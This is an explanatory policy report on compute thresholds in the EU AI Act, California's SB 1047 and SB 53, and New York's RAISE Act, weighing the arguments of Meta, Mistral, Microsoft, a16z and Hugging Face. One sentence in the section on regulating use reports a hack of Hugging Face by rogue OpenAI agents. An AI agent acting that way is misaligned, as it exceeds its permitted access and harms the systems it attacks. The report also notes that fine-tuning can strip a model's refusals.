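# What AI companies and open-source developers say about tiered compute thresholds in AI law

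## What do the compute thresholds require, and which developers do they reach?

A compute threshold in an AI law is a set amount of computation used to train a model. Developers whose models exceed it take on duties that other developers do not have, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a public authority. The European Union, California and New York have all included compute thresholds in legislation. The EU has two, which is why people speak of tiers.

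Companies that build AI models, and investors that fund them, have argued about compute thresholds from the start. The names that come up repeatedly are Meta, which publishes its Llama models for anyone to download; Mistral, a French developer; Microsoft; Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm; and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models. Most of their statements concern a particular law or threshold, so this section explains where the thresholds are set, what follows from crossing them, and whose models do.

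### Counting training compute

A developer trains a language model by running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and gives the usual estimate:

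training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, which it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in the paper.

The EU sets a lower threshold at 10^23 FLOP and an upper one at 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. That is 380 times the lower threshold and 3.8 times the upper one, which puts the model in the EU's top tier. The American state laws, including California's, set their threshold at 10^26, and the model's pre-training compute is only 38% of that. Later stages also count under these laws, but they would have had to use over one and a half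 times as much compute as pre-training to take the model past 10^26.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train their models, estimates that the two smaller Llama 3 models took 7.2 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both figures fall between the EU's lower and upper thresholds.

"Mixture-of-experts" models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only these active parameters in the formula. One of the models it lists, Trinity Large, has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25 and place the model in the wrong EU tier.

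### The EU's two tiers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a general tier with a systemic-risk tier on top of it. The general tier covers every "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. The Act sets no compute threshold for this tier, but European Commission guidelines from July 2025 do. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), by the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission looks for at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, and competence at many distinct tasks. The threshold is only indicative, so a model below it can still qualify, and one above it can fall outside the tier, for instance if it only models the weather.

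Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* lists what the provider of such a model (roughly, the company that puts it on the market) has to do:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date
- give information to companies that build on the model
- comply with copyright rules
- publish a summary of the training content

Most of this is paperwork, and the Act exempts some open-source models from part of it. Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against attack. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show compliance.

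Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". It is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

A provider can contest the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will, and it may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject these arguments. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, by applying the criteria in Annex 13, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria include training compute, the number of parameters, and the size or quality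 of the data set.

The threshold can also change, though it was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Recital 111, also on Mishcon de Reya's site, calls the threshold initial. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing.

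The duties in both tiers began to apply on 2 August 2025, though for models already on the market by then, the Act as adopted gave providers until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The rules apply wherever a company is headquartered, and refusing a request for information can by itself bring a fine. The Act may also cover models that their developers never release publicly, Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

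### SB 1047, the bill that failed

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) in August 2024. The bill would have applied to "covered models". Under the main test, a model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A second branch of the definition covered expensive fine-tuning of a model that was already covered. Llama 3.1 405B does not meet the 10^26 condition, so the bill would not have applied to it.

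The debate about the bill tended to overlook how its compute and cost thresholds interacted. A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar per 10^18 operations. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* put the cost of a 10^23 FLOP model in 2024 at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which is at least a few dollars per 10^18. At those prices, any model over the compute threshold would also have comfortably exceeded the cost threshold. The cost threshold would have begun to exempt models only after prices fell a lot. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million was set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation, so no regulation could have extended the bill to a new model that cost less than that to train.

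The duties were much heavier than the EU's. Before training started, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build in the ability to shut the model down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

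For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model right at the $100 million cost threshold, that is at most $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a test based on size and cost would miss dangerous smaller models.

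### California and New York add a revenue line

A year later, on 29 September 2025, California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It kept the 10^26-operation threshold but dropped the training-cost test. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text held in the legislation database AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

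The law therefore applies only to developers of sufficiently large models, and it places more requirements on large companies. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk) and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

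SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with a 10^26 FLOP model and little income has reporting duties under the law but faces no civil penalty for neglecting them.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, and also removed independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers are covered. Instead of that power, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, which the legislature would have to act on.

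New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version lawmakers first approved combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, much as SB 1047 had, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's definitions. They replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

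The definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match California's almost word for word, but some of its duties are stricter. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of that office's costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it does not cover companies that only use other firms' models or build applications on them.

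### Who is above the lines

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that probably used less but that it cannot rule out. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 must be higher.

The estimates are also rough. Many developers publish too little information to use the formula above, and in those cases Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so they would fall below the 10^25 threshold if their estimates were modestly too high. One of them is the first Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10^25. Its successor, Mistral Large 2, is at 2.1 × 10^25.

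Twelve developers account for the whole list, among them Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, which is already more than the "handful" the Commission had in mind in 2024. Only two models on the list have a numerical estimate above the American threshold of 10^26: Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Meta has no model among them. Its revenue is many times $500 million, but revenue matters under SB 53 and the RAISE Act only once a company has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26.

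If the thresholds stay where they are, they will cover many more models within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. By then, California's 10^26 threshold would cover several times as many models as the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 did in mid-2025.

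A company's stake in these laws depends on which tier its models fall into and how it makes money. Meta and Mistral have models in the EU's top tier and offer some of their models as free downloads, so duties that continue after a model's release affect them more than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Hugging Face trains small models, but its business depends on other people sharing theirs. Andreessen Horowitz trains no models, but these laws affect it through the companies it has invested in.

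| Actor | What it sells or funds | Highest tier its models reach |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising; releases Llama models free under its own licence | EU systemic-risk tier (Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25) |
| Mistral | Access to its models and custom versions for businesses; releases some models openly | EU systemic-risk tier (Mistral Large 2, about 2.1 × 10^25) |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing, including access to OpenAI's models | No model of its own on Epoch AI's list above 10^25 |
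| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital for AI start-ups, Mistral among them | None of its own |
| Hugging Face | Paid hosting, computing and business accounts on its model-sharing site | EU general tier (SmolLM3-3B, 1.9 × 10^23 according to *UberWeb*) |
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Access to models they mostly keep closed; Google also sells advertising and cloud computing | EU systemic-risk tier; Claude Opus 4 probably also above 10^26 |

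## Do developers accept training compute as the test, and where would they set the line?

Few of the companies and investors in this debate regard training compute as a good measure of how dangerous a model is, but they draw different conclusions. Mistral's chief executive and Andreessen Horowitz have argued against regulating models at all. Microsoft would accept compute thresholds for now but asks the EU to raise its upper one tenfold. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to businesses, would judge models by what they can do.

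### Regulating use instead of models

Arthur Mensch, co-founder and chief executive of Mistral, argued against model rules in November 2023, while EU negotiators were still working on the AI Act. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he said in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Mensch compared language models to the programming language C, which governments don't ban even though people can use it to write malware, which is banned. He saw language models as a more abstract way of programming a computer, and saw nothing in their behavior that would justify treating them differently.

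Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in Mistral, takes the same position. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, its general partner Anjney Midha (2024) called for "zero liability at the model layer" and for laws aimed at people who misuse models. On 2 August 2024, the firm wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed at the technology adds little because building biological weapons and mounting large cyberattacks are already crimes (a16z, 2024).

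This works best if harm starts with a malicious user. Someone who writes malware with a C compiler must already have the skill to do it, whereas a capable model supplies part of that skill. An AI agent can also do damage that no user asked for. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was warning that incidents such as a hack of Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents would probably recur. Midha had called it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. The hack falls far short of that, but it is unclear whom a law against malicious users would punish for it.

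Midha also objects to compute in particular, comparing it to the steel in a car, which separates a truck from a sedan but is a poor guide to what either can do. Midha adds that because algorithms keep improving, models that need far less than 10^26 FLOP will soon match today's 10^26 FLOP models, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". The premise is sound, but better algorithms have the opposite effect. If a model reaches the same ability with less compute, it falls below a fixed threshold and the law no longer covers it. Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets are what bring more models above the threshold.

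### Would SB 1047 have caught start-ups?

SB 1047's main test had two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power, and Wiener relied on the second to reassure start-ups. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he answered attacks on the bill from Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator in a public letter in July 2024. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if the developer of a model costing more than $100 million skipped its safety evaluation or took no steps against catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe then occurred. This slightly understated the reach of the bill as it later passed, which also allowed a penalty for an imminent threat to public safety.

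Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener in its August letter, first arguing that the bill would burden start-ups through "arbitrary and shifting thresholds". The text of the bill contradicts much of the argument.

Early-stage start-ups routinely have training costs above $100 million, according to a16z. As evidence, it notes that many AI start-ups, including several in its own portfolio, have raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the bill counted the cost of computing power for a single model, not money raised.

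The letter then counts "at least three existing models" above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations in the bill: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. But the clause, which the letter quotes one sentence earlier, applies that threshold to compute spent on fine-tuning a model the bill already covers, and the figures for the three models are for their original training. No model with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list had by then reached the 10^26 operations needed to be covered, so the correct count, based on public estimates, was zero.

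The letter counted three covered models and predicted that the number would "at least triple within the year", because training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. That rate measures growth in the size of models, not in their number, so the prediction would not follow even from a correct count. Still, the letter was right that models would soon cross the threshold. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 passed 10^26 in the first half of 2025. Their developers, xAI and Anthropic, were young companies but had raised billions of dollars.

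The letter also calls it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds will soon cover many start-ups, citing Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. But under the $100 million condition, cheaper compute takes models out of the bill's scope. Suppose compute costs $3 per 10^18 operations, in keeping with 2024 prices. A 10^26 FLOP model then costs $300 million, and the bill covers it. If the price halves every two years, the same model costs $150 million after two years and less than $100 million after a little over three, when the bill no longer covers it. After four years, a developer would have to use more than 1.3 × 10^26 operations to be covered.

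Start-ups could have come into scope by spending more. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year while its price falls by about 30%, the cost of the largest training run nearly triples each year (4.1 × 0.71 ≈ 2.9). Over time, more companies would have spent over $100 million on a single model, but a company that spends that much can probably afford a safety protocol.

Both Midha's interviewer and the letter cite the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. Those controls measured speed in operations per second, while SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. At the speed the letter gives for an iPhone 14, 15.8 trillion operations per second, one phone would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. The history does support the more modest point that fixed numbers in technology law go out of date.

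The "shifting" half of the complaint is fairer, because a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027. The letter objects that the bill put no limits on this power. Daniel Jeffries, who runs the AI start-up Kentaurus AI, had the same worry and told Goldman that officials could move the threshold up or down overnight. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million condition, so developers of new models that cost less would still have been protected.

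Midha is more convincing on the cost condition, arguing that nobody had defined training cost. It was unclear whether it included buying data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs or the people who rate a model's answers, and whether a developer fine-tuning somebody else's model had to count the cost of the original. Midha feared that large companies would lobby for definitions that suited them. The final text settles most of this by counting only computing power, which excludes salaries and data purchases. It is less clear how a developer should treat failed or preliminary runs.

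Hugging Face was more sympathetic to the bill. Its researcher Yacine Jernite told Goldman that making developers more accountable was in line with the company's past positions. But Jernite objected that the bill was written as if only large companies trained models, when public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers do too. Those groups do train models, but few would have met the bill's threshold of $100 million per model.

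### The veto, and the turn to revenue

Andreessen Horowitz feared that the thresholds would catch too many small developers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for nearly the opposite reasons. In his veto message, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on how people use a system, for example whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

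The first objection identifies a real weakness of any compute threshold, because better algorithms let smaller models match larger ones. Midha's argument failed for the same reason. The second objection is less convincing, because SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes such as biological attacks, and a model's ability to help with those does not depend on whether a bank also uses it to assess loans. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which still had the 10^26 threshold.

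SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the $500 million revenue threshold, instead of training cost, to decide which developers face the heaviest duties. Revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, but it is easy to check. It also addresses the worry about start-ups more directly than training cost does, since a young company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before it earns much. It does not address Midha's basic objection, because both laws still regulate the developers of models and not the people who misuse them.

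### Microsoft's case for 10^26

In Europe, the argument has been about where to set the thresholds. The European Commission's draft guidelines of April 2025 set the lower one, for general-purpose models, at 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it to 10^23 three months later. In the draft, the Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the best metric for legal certainty at the time, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

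Microsoft broadly agreed with the Commission's reasoning. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a short paper it sent to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, Microsoft calls direct evaluation of a model's capabilities the best measure, but prefers compute among simple quantities. It considers the amount of training data less reliable, because quality matters more than volume, and the amount of money invested even less closely related to what a model can do. It adds that providers already have to track compute to work out how much energy they use. The paper appears in the German parliament's lobbying register under Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024).

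Compute has accounting problems much like those Midha found in training cost. Microsoft notes that there is no standard method for measuring compute, and it asks the EU to accept robust estimates. It also wants to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Usually only part of such a data set ends up in the final training run, and Microsoft says that isolating the compute for that part is technically infeasible.

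Microsoft's main request was that the European Commission raise the threshold for the systemic-risk tier from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the tier's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. It argued that the lower threshold covers less capable models than the law was meant for.

By Epoch AI's estimates, few models besides Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have stayed in the EU's upper tier under Microsoft's proposed threshold. Every Meta and Mistral model would have left it, unless the Commission designated it individually. Microsoft asks for a different number, but the paper takes no position on whether the EU should have two tiers.

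Other companies want a higher threshold too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to simplify EU digital law. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package did not raise an "outdated compute threshold", Euronews (2025) reported.

### Testing capabilities

In its May 2025 response to the draft guidelines, BSA (2025) called the compute test "in essence, an arbitrary threshold" and proposed a qualitative test of whether a model's core capabilities pose the significant risks that the Act covers. The submission's summary calls this a "flexible, risk-based approach" (BSA, 2025). The complaint is mainly about which models count as general-purpose, so it should not be read as a view on the 10^25 threshold.

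BSA says that a threshold the Commission keeps revising makes it hard for companies, especially small ones, to plan their investments. That concern also counts against a qualitative test, which would make planning even harder because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. BSA gives the example of a company that adapts a model to filter emails, which it says should not have the duties of a large developer. But the draft already let providers of narrow-purpose models rebut the presumption with evidence of narrower functionality.

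Microsoft recognises that capability tests are difficult because models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, developers often replace the benchmarks, and nobody has standardised them. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* therefore proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to compute until the methods improve. A provider above the compute threshold would choose the test if it expected to benefit, and a provider below the threshold would have no reason to take it. Unless the Commission could also apply the test, it would only remove models from the tier and would not address Newsom's concern about small but dangerous models.

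Hugging Face lists a response to the same consultation, also from May 2025, among its policy papers. Its guide for open-source developers, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, describes the 10^25 threshold as capturing, for the moment, only models at or near the frontier. This description explains the law without endorsing the threshold. It was also becoming less accurate by mid-2025, when the tier included models more than a year old.

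Mistral has moved somewhat from Mensch's 2023 position. *European AI*, its April 2026 set of policy proposals, asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models but does not suggest a number. It also proposes thresholds for other purposes. Developers training models in the EU above some unspecified level of compute would have to use certified European infrastructure, particularly for the public sector and critical uses. AI providers with more than €500 million in annual revenue would have to report the environmental impact of their systems before they could bid for public contracts. These proposals show that Mistral is willing to sort developers by compute and revenue, but their aims are industrial and environmental, so they do not show that it accepts compute as a measure of danger.

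### How much time would 10^26 buy?

If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate in the Andreessen Horowitz letter, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

ln 10 / ln 4.1 ≈ 1.63 years, or about 20 months.

A developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, when Microsoft sent its paper, would therefore reach 10^26 around February 2027. It would take 17 months at fivefold annual growth and 25 months at threefold, so the estimate is not very sensitive to the growth rate. The change would have given the leading companies no extra time, because Grok-3 was already past 10^26.

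So a single increase puts the problem off by about two years. A threshold that moves with the frontier would last longer. The Centre for the Governance of AI also considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Its median forecast was that this rule would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would grow faster each year. But a developer's duties would then depend on how much compute its largest rival had used, which the rival may not disclose.

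### The EU's review of the threshold

Governments have also pressed for a change. In a document dated 20 January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the systemic-risk threshold and the tier's other criteria by 2 August 2025, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, Germany had joined France in asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Some independent experts also wanted a revision, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. The Commission can change the number by itself through a delegated act, and it planned to brief member states that September, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

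The September date passed without a new threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed 10^25 in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026 to address problems such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The threshold was still 10^25 that July.

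By then, eighteen months had passed since France's request. At 4.1-fold growth a year, frontier training compute rises about eightfold in that time, so the delay alone would have used up most of the room that raising the threshold to 10^26 was meant to create.

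## What rules do developers want for fine-tuned and open-weight models?

Most people who build on a large AI model start with one that someone else trained. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, or connect it to other software. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they can do this without the original developer knowing.

Companies that modify models do not want to take on the original developer's duties, and companies that release weights do not want to be held responsible for what other people do to those weights. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but a law that fully met both would leave nobody responsible for a modified model.

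The amounts of compute involved are usually small. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on one billion tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books, takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

At the 2024 price of roughly $3 per 10^18 operations, that costs about $7,300.

### Fine-tuning under SB 1047

Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Fine-tuning with less compute would have produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer would have kept some responsibility. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) describes a July draft under which copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning also counted as derivatives.

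Wiener's amendments of 15 August 2024 added a second condition for counting a fine-tuner as a developer, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presents this as a protection for open source in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer, and no state agency could change the $10 million figure.

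At first the $10 million condition would have exempted nobody, since reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $90 million at $3 per 10^18 operations. The condition mattered because a state agency could have lowered the threshold starting in 2027. However low the agency set it, developers using less than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations would still have been exempt, because that much compute would have cost $10 million at the same price.

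| What someone does to a covered model | Draft before 15 August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, for over $10 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| Fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, for $10 million or less | New covered model | Neither a covered model nor a listed derivative |
| Fine-tunes it with fewer operations, for over $10 million | Derivative | Derivative |
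| Fine-tunes it with fewer operations, for $10 million or less | Derivative | Not on the list of derivatives |
| Copies it unchanged, or combines it with other software | Derivative | Derivative |

The fourth row looks like a drafting mistake. In the final text passed by the California Legislature, the $10 million condition also appears in the definition of a derivative, so cheaper fine-tunes don't count as derivatives. Supporters of the bill do not seem to have intended this. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also treats fine-tunes below the compute threshold as derivatives. Even with this gap, the original developer would still have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, and the bill also covered harm that the original model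 materially enabled.

a16z made a much broader claim in its letter of 2 August 2024, that anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm noted that the definition of a derivative had no minimum for compute or cost. This was true of the draft, but the duties fell on developers, and making a derivative did not turn someone into a developer. The draft, as summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required "a sufficient quantity of computing power" for that.

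The claim was already wrong in August, when the bill was still a draft. Even if Llama 3.1 405B had been large enough to be a covered model, the person doing the one-billion-token fine-tune would have had no developer duties, because the fine-tune uses only about 1/12,000 of the compute in the draft's 3 × 10^25 threshold. The error is clearer under the final text, because the fine-tune's $7,300 cost is far below the $10 million threshold.

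The draft left unclear whether people who fine-tune an open-weight model had to count fine-tuning done before its release, even though they might not know the amount. According to Calvin, the amendments settled this by giving duties only to people who do the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves.

California's current law, SB 53, is less clear on this point. It counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 FLOP model may, on one reading, become a frontier developer itself. SB 53 has no $10 million minimum to rule that out. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, original developers are better off than under SB 1047 because the new law does not make them liable for what others do with their models.

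### Shutting down copies

Original developers had more reason to worry about SB 1047 than modifiers did. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta also argued developers would release fewer models openly if they feared being held responsible for every use of their code. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing".

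One fear concerned the "full shutdown" requirement. A developer can easily shut down a model on its own servers but has practically no way to shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

Wiener had said that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. a16z pointed out in part F of its letter that the draft attached the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to covered models. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) gives the same definition, so a16z had read it correctly. A decent counterargument was that the draft classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the control limit would have applied to downloaded copies. The Assembly committee had assured open-source developers in June that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", but a company deciding whether to release a model would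 want more than a committee's assurance.

The final text met their request by limiting the shutdown duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer" and to derivatives the developer controls. Once a developer had published the weights, the duty would not have covered other people's copies.

Part F also argues that every model would need a kill switch, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. This is unconvincing, since a company about to spend more than $100 million on computing power will have planned the size of the run. Part F further argues that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That would be a serious problem for a switch built into the weights, but the final bill let developers choose the method, and a developer could cut the power to its own machines.

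### Vouching for copies

The amendments did less to address the other half of the objection, that a developer cannot vouch for versions of its model it has never seen. The final bill limited the shutdown and incident-reporting duties to derivatives the developer controlled, but did not limit other duties this way. The developer still had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable.

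Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains why the bill could have worried Meta's lawyers. Meta trains its models to refuse requests for help with things like cyberattacks and bomb-making, but fine-tuning can easily remove those refusals, and Meta probably can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from doing it. The only way to comply might be to withhold the weights.

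Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, raised a similar concern in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He quoted a duty to protect against unsafe modifications of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives", followed by an ellipsis. Both the final text and the Assembly committee's summary of the June draft have the words "controlled by the developer" there. Leaving them out makes the duty look much wider than it was. Even with those words, the duty to protect against unsafe modifications of the covered model itself is awkward for anyone who publishes weights.

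Ng's other, stronger complaint was that developers had to state, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause, when even leading researchers were unsure. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and made clear that a developer was responsible only for harm it had caused or materially enabled. A developer would usually not be liable if an attacker could have done the same damage without the model.

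These changes make the duty manageable for many open-weight models. A developer can fine-tune its own model to remove the refusals and then measure how much help it gives with, say, a biological weapon, without having to predict every modification. The developer has a good case for releasing the model if it gives very little help. If it gives a lot, the bill might well have prevented the release, and Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that this was how it should work.

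The harder cases are models with both dangerous and protective uses. A model that helps attackers break into computer systems may also help defenders find weaknesses first. Understanding AI notes that it was unclear whether Meta could have cited such protective uses to argue that a risk was reasonable. The final text's factors for judging reasonable care include how a developer's safety protocol compares with those of its peers, but not the benefits of releasing a model.

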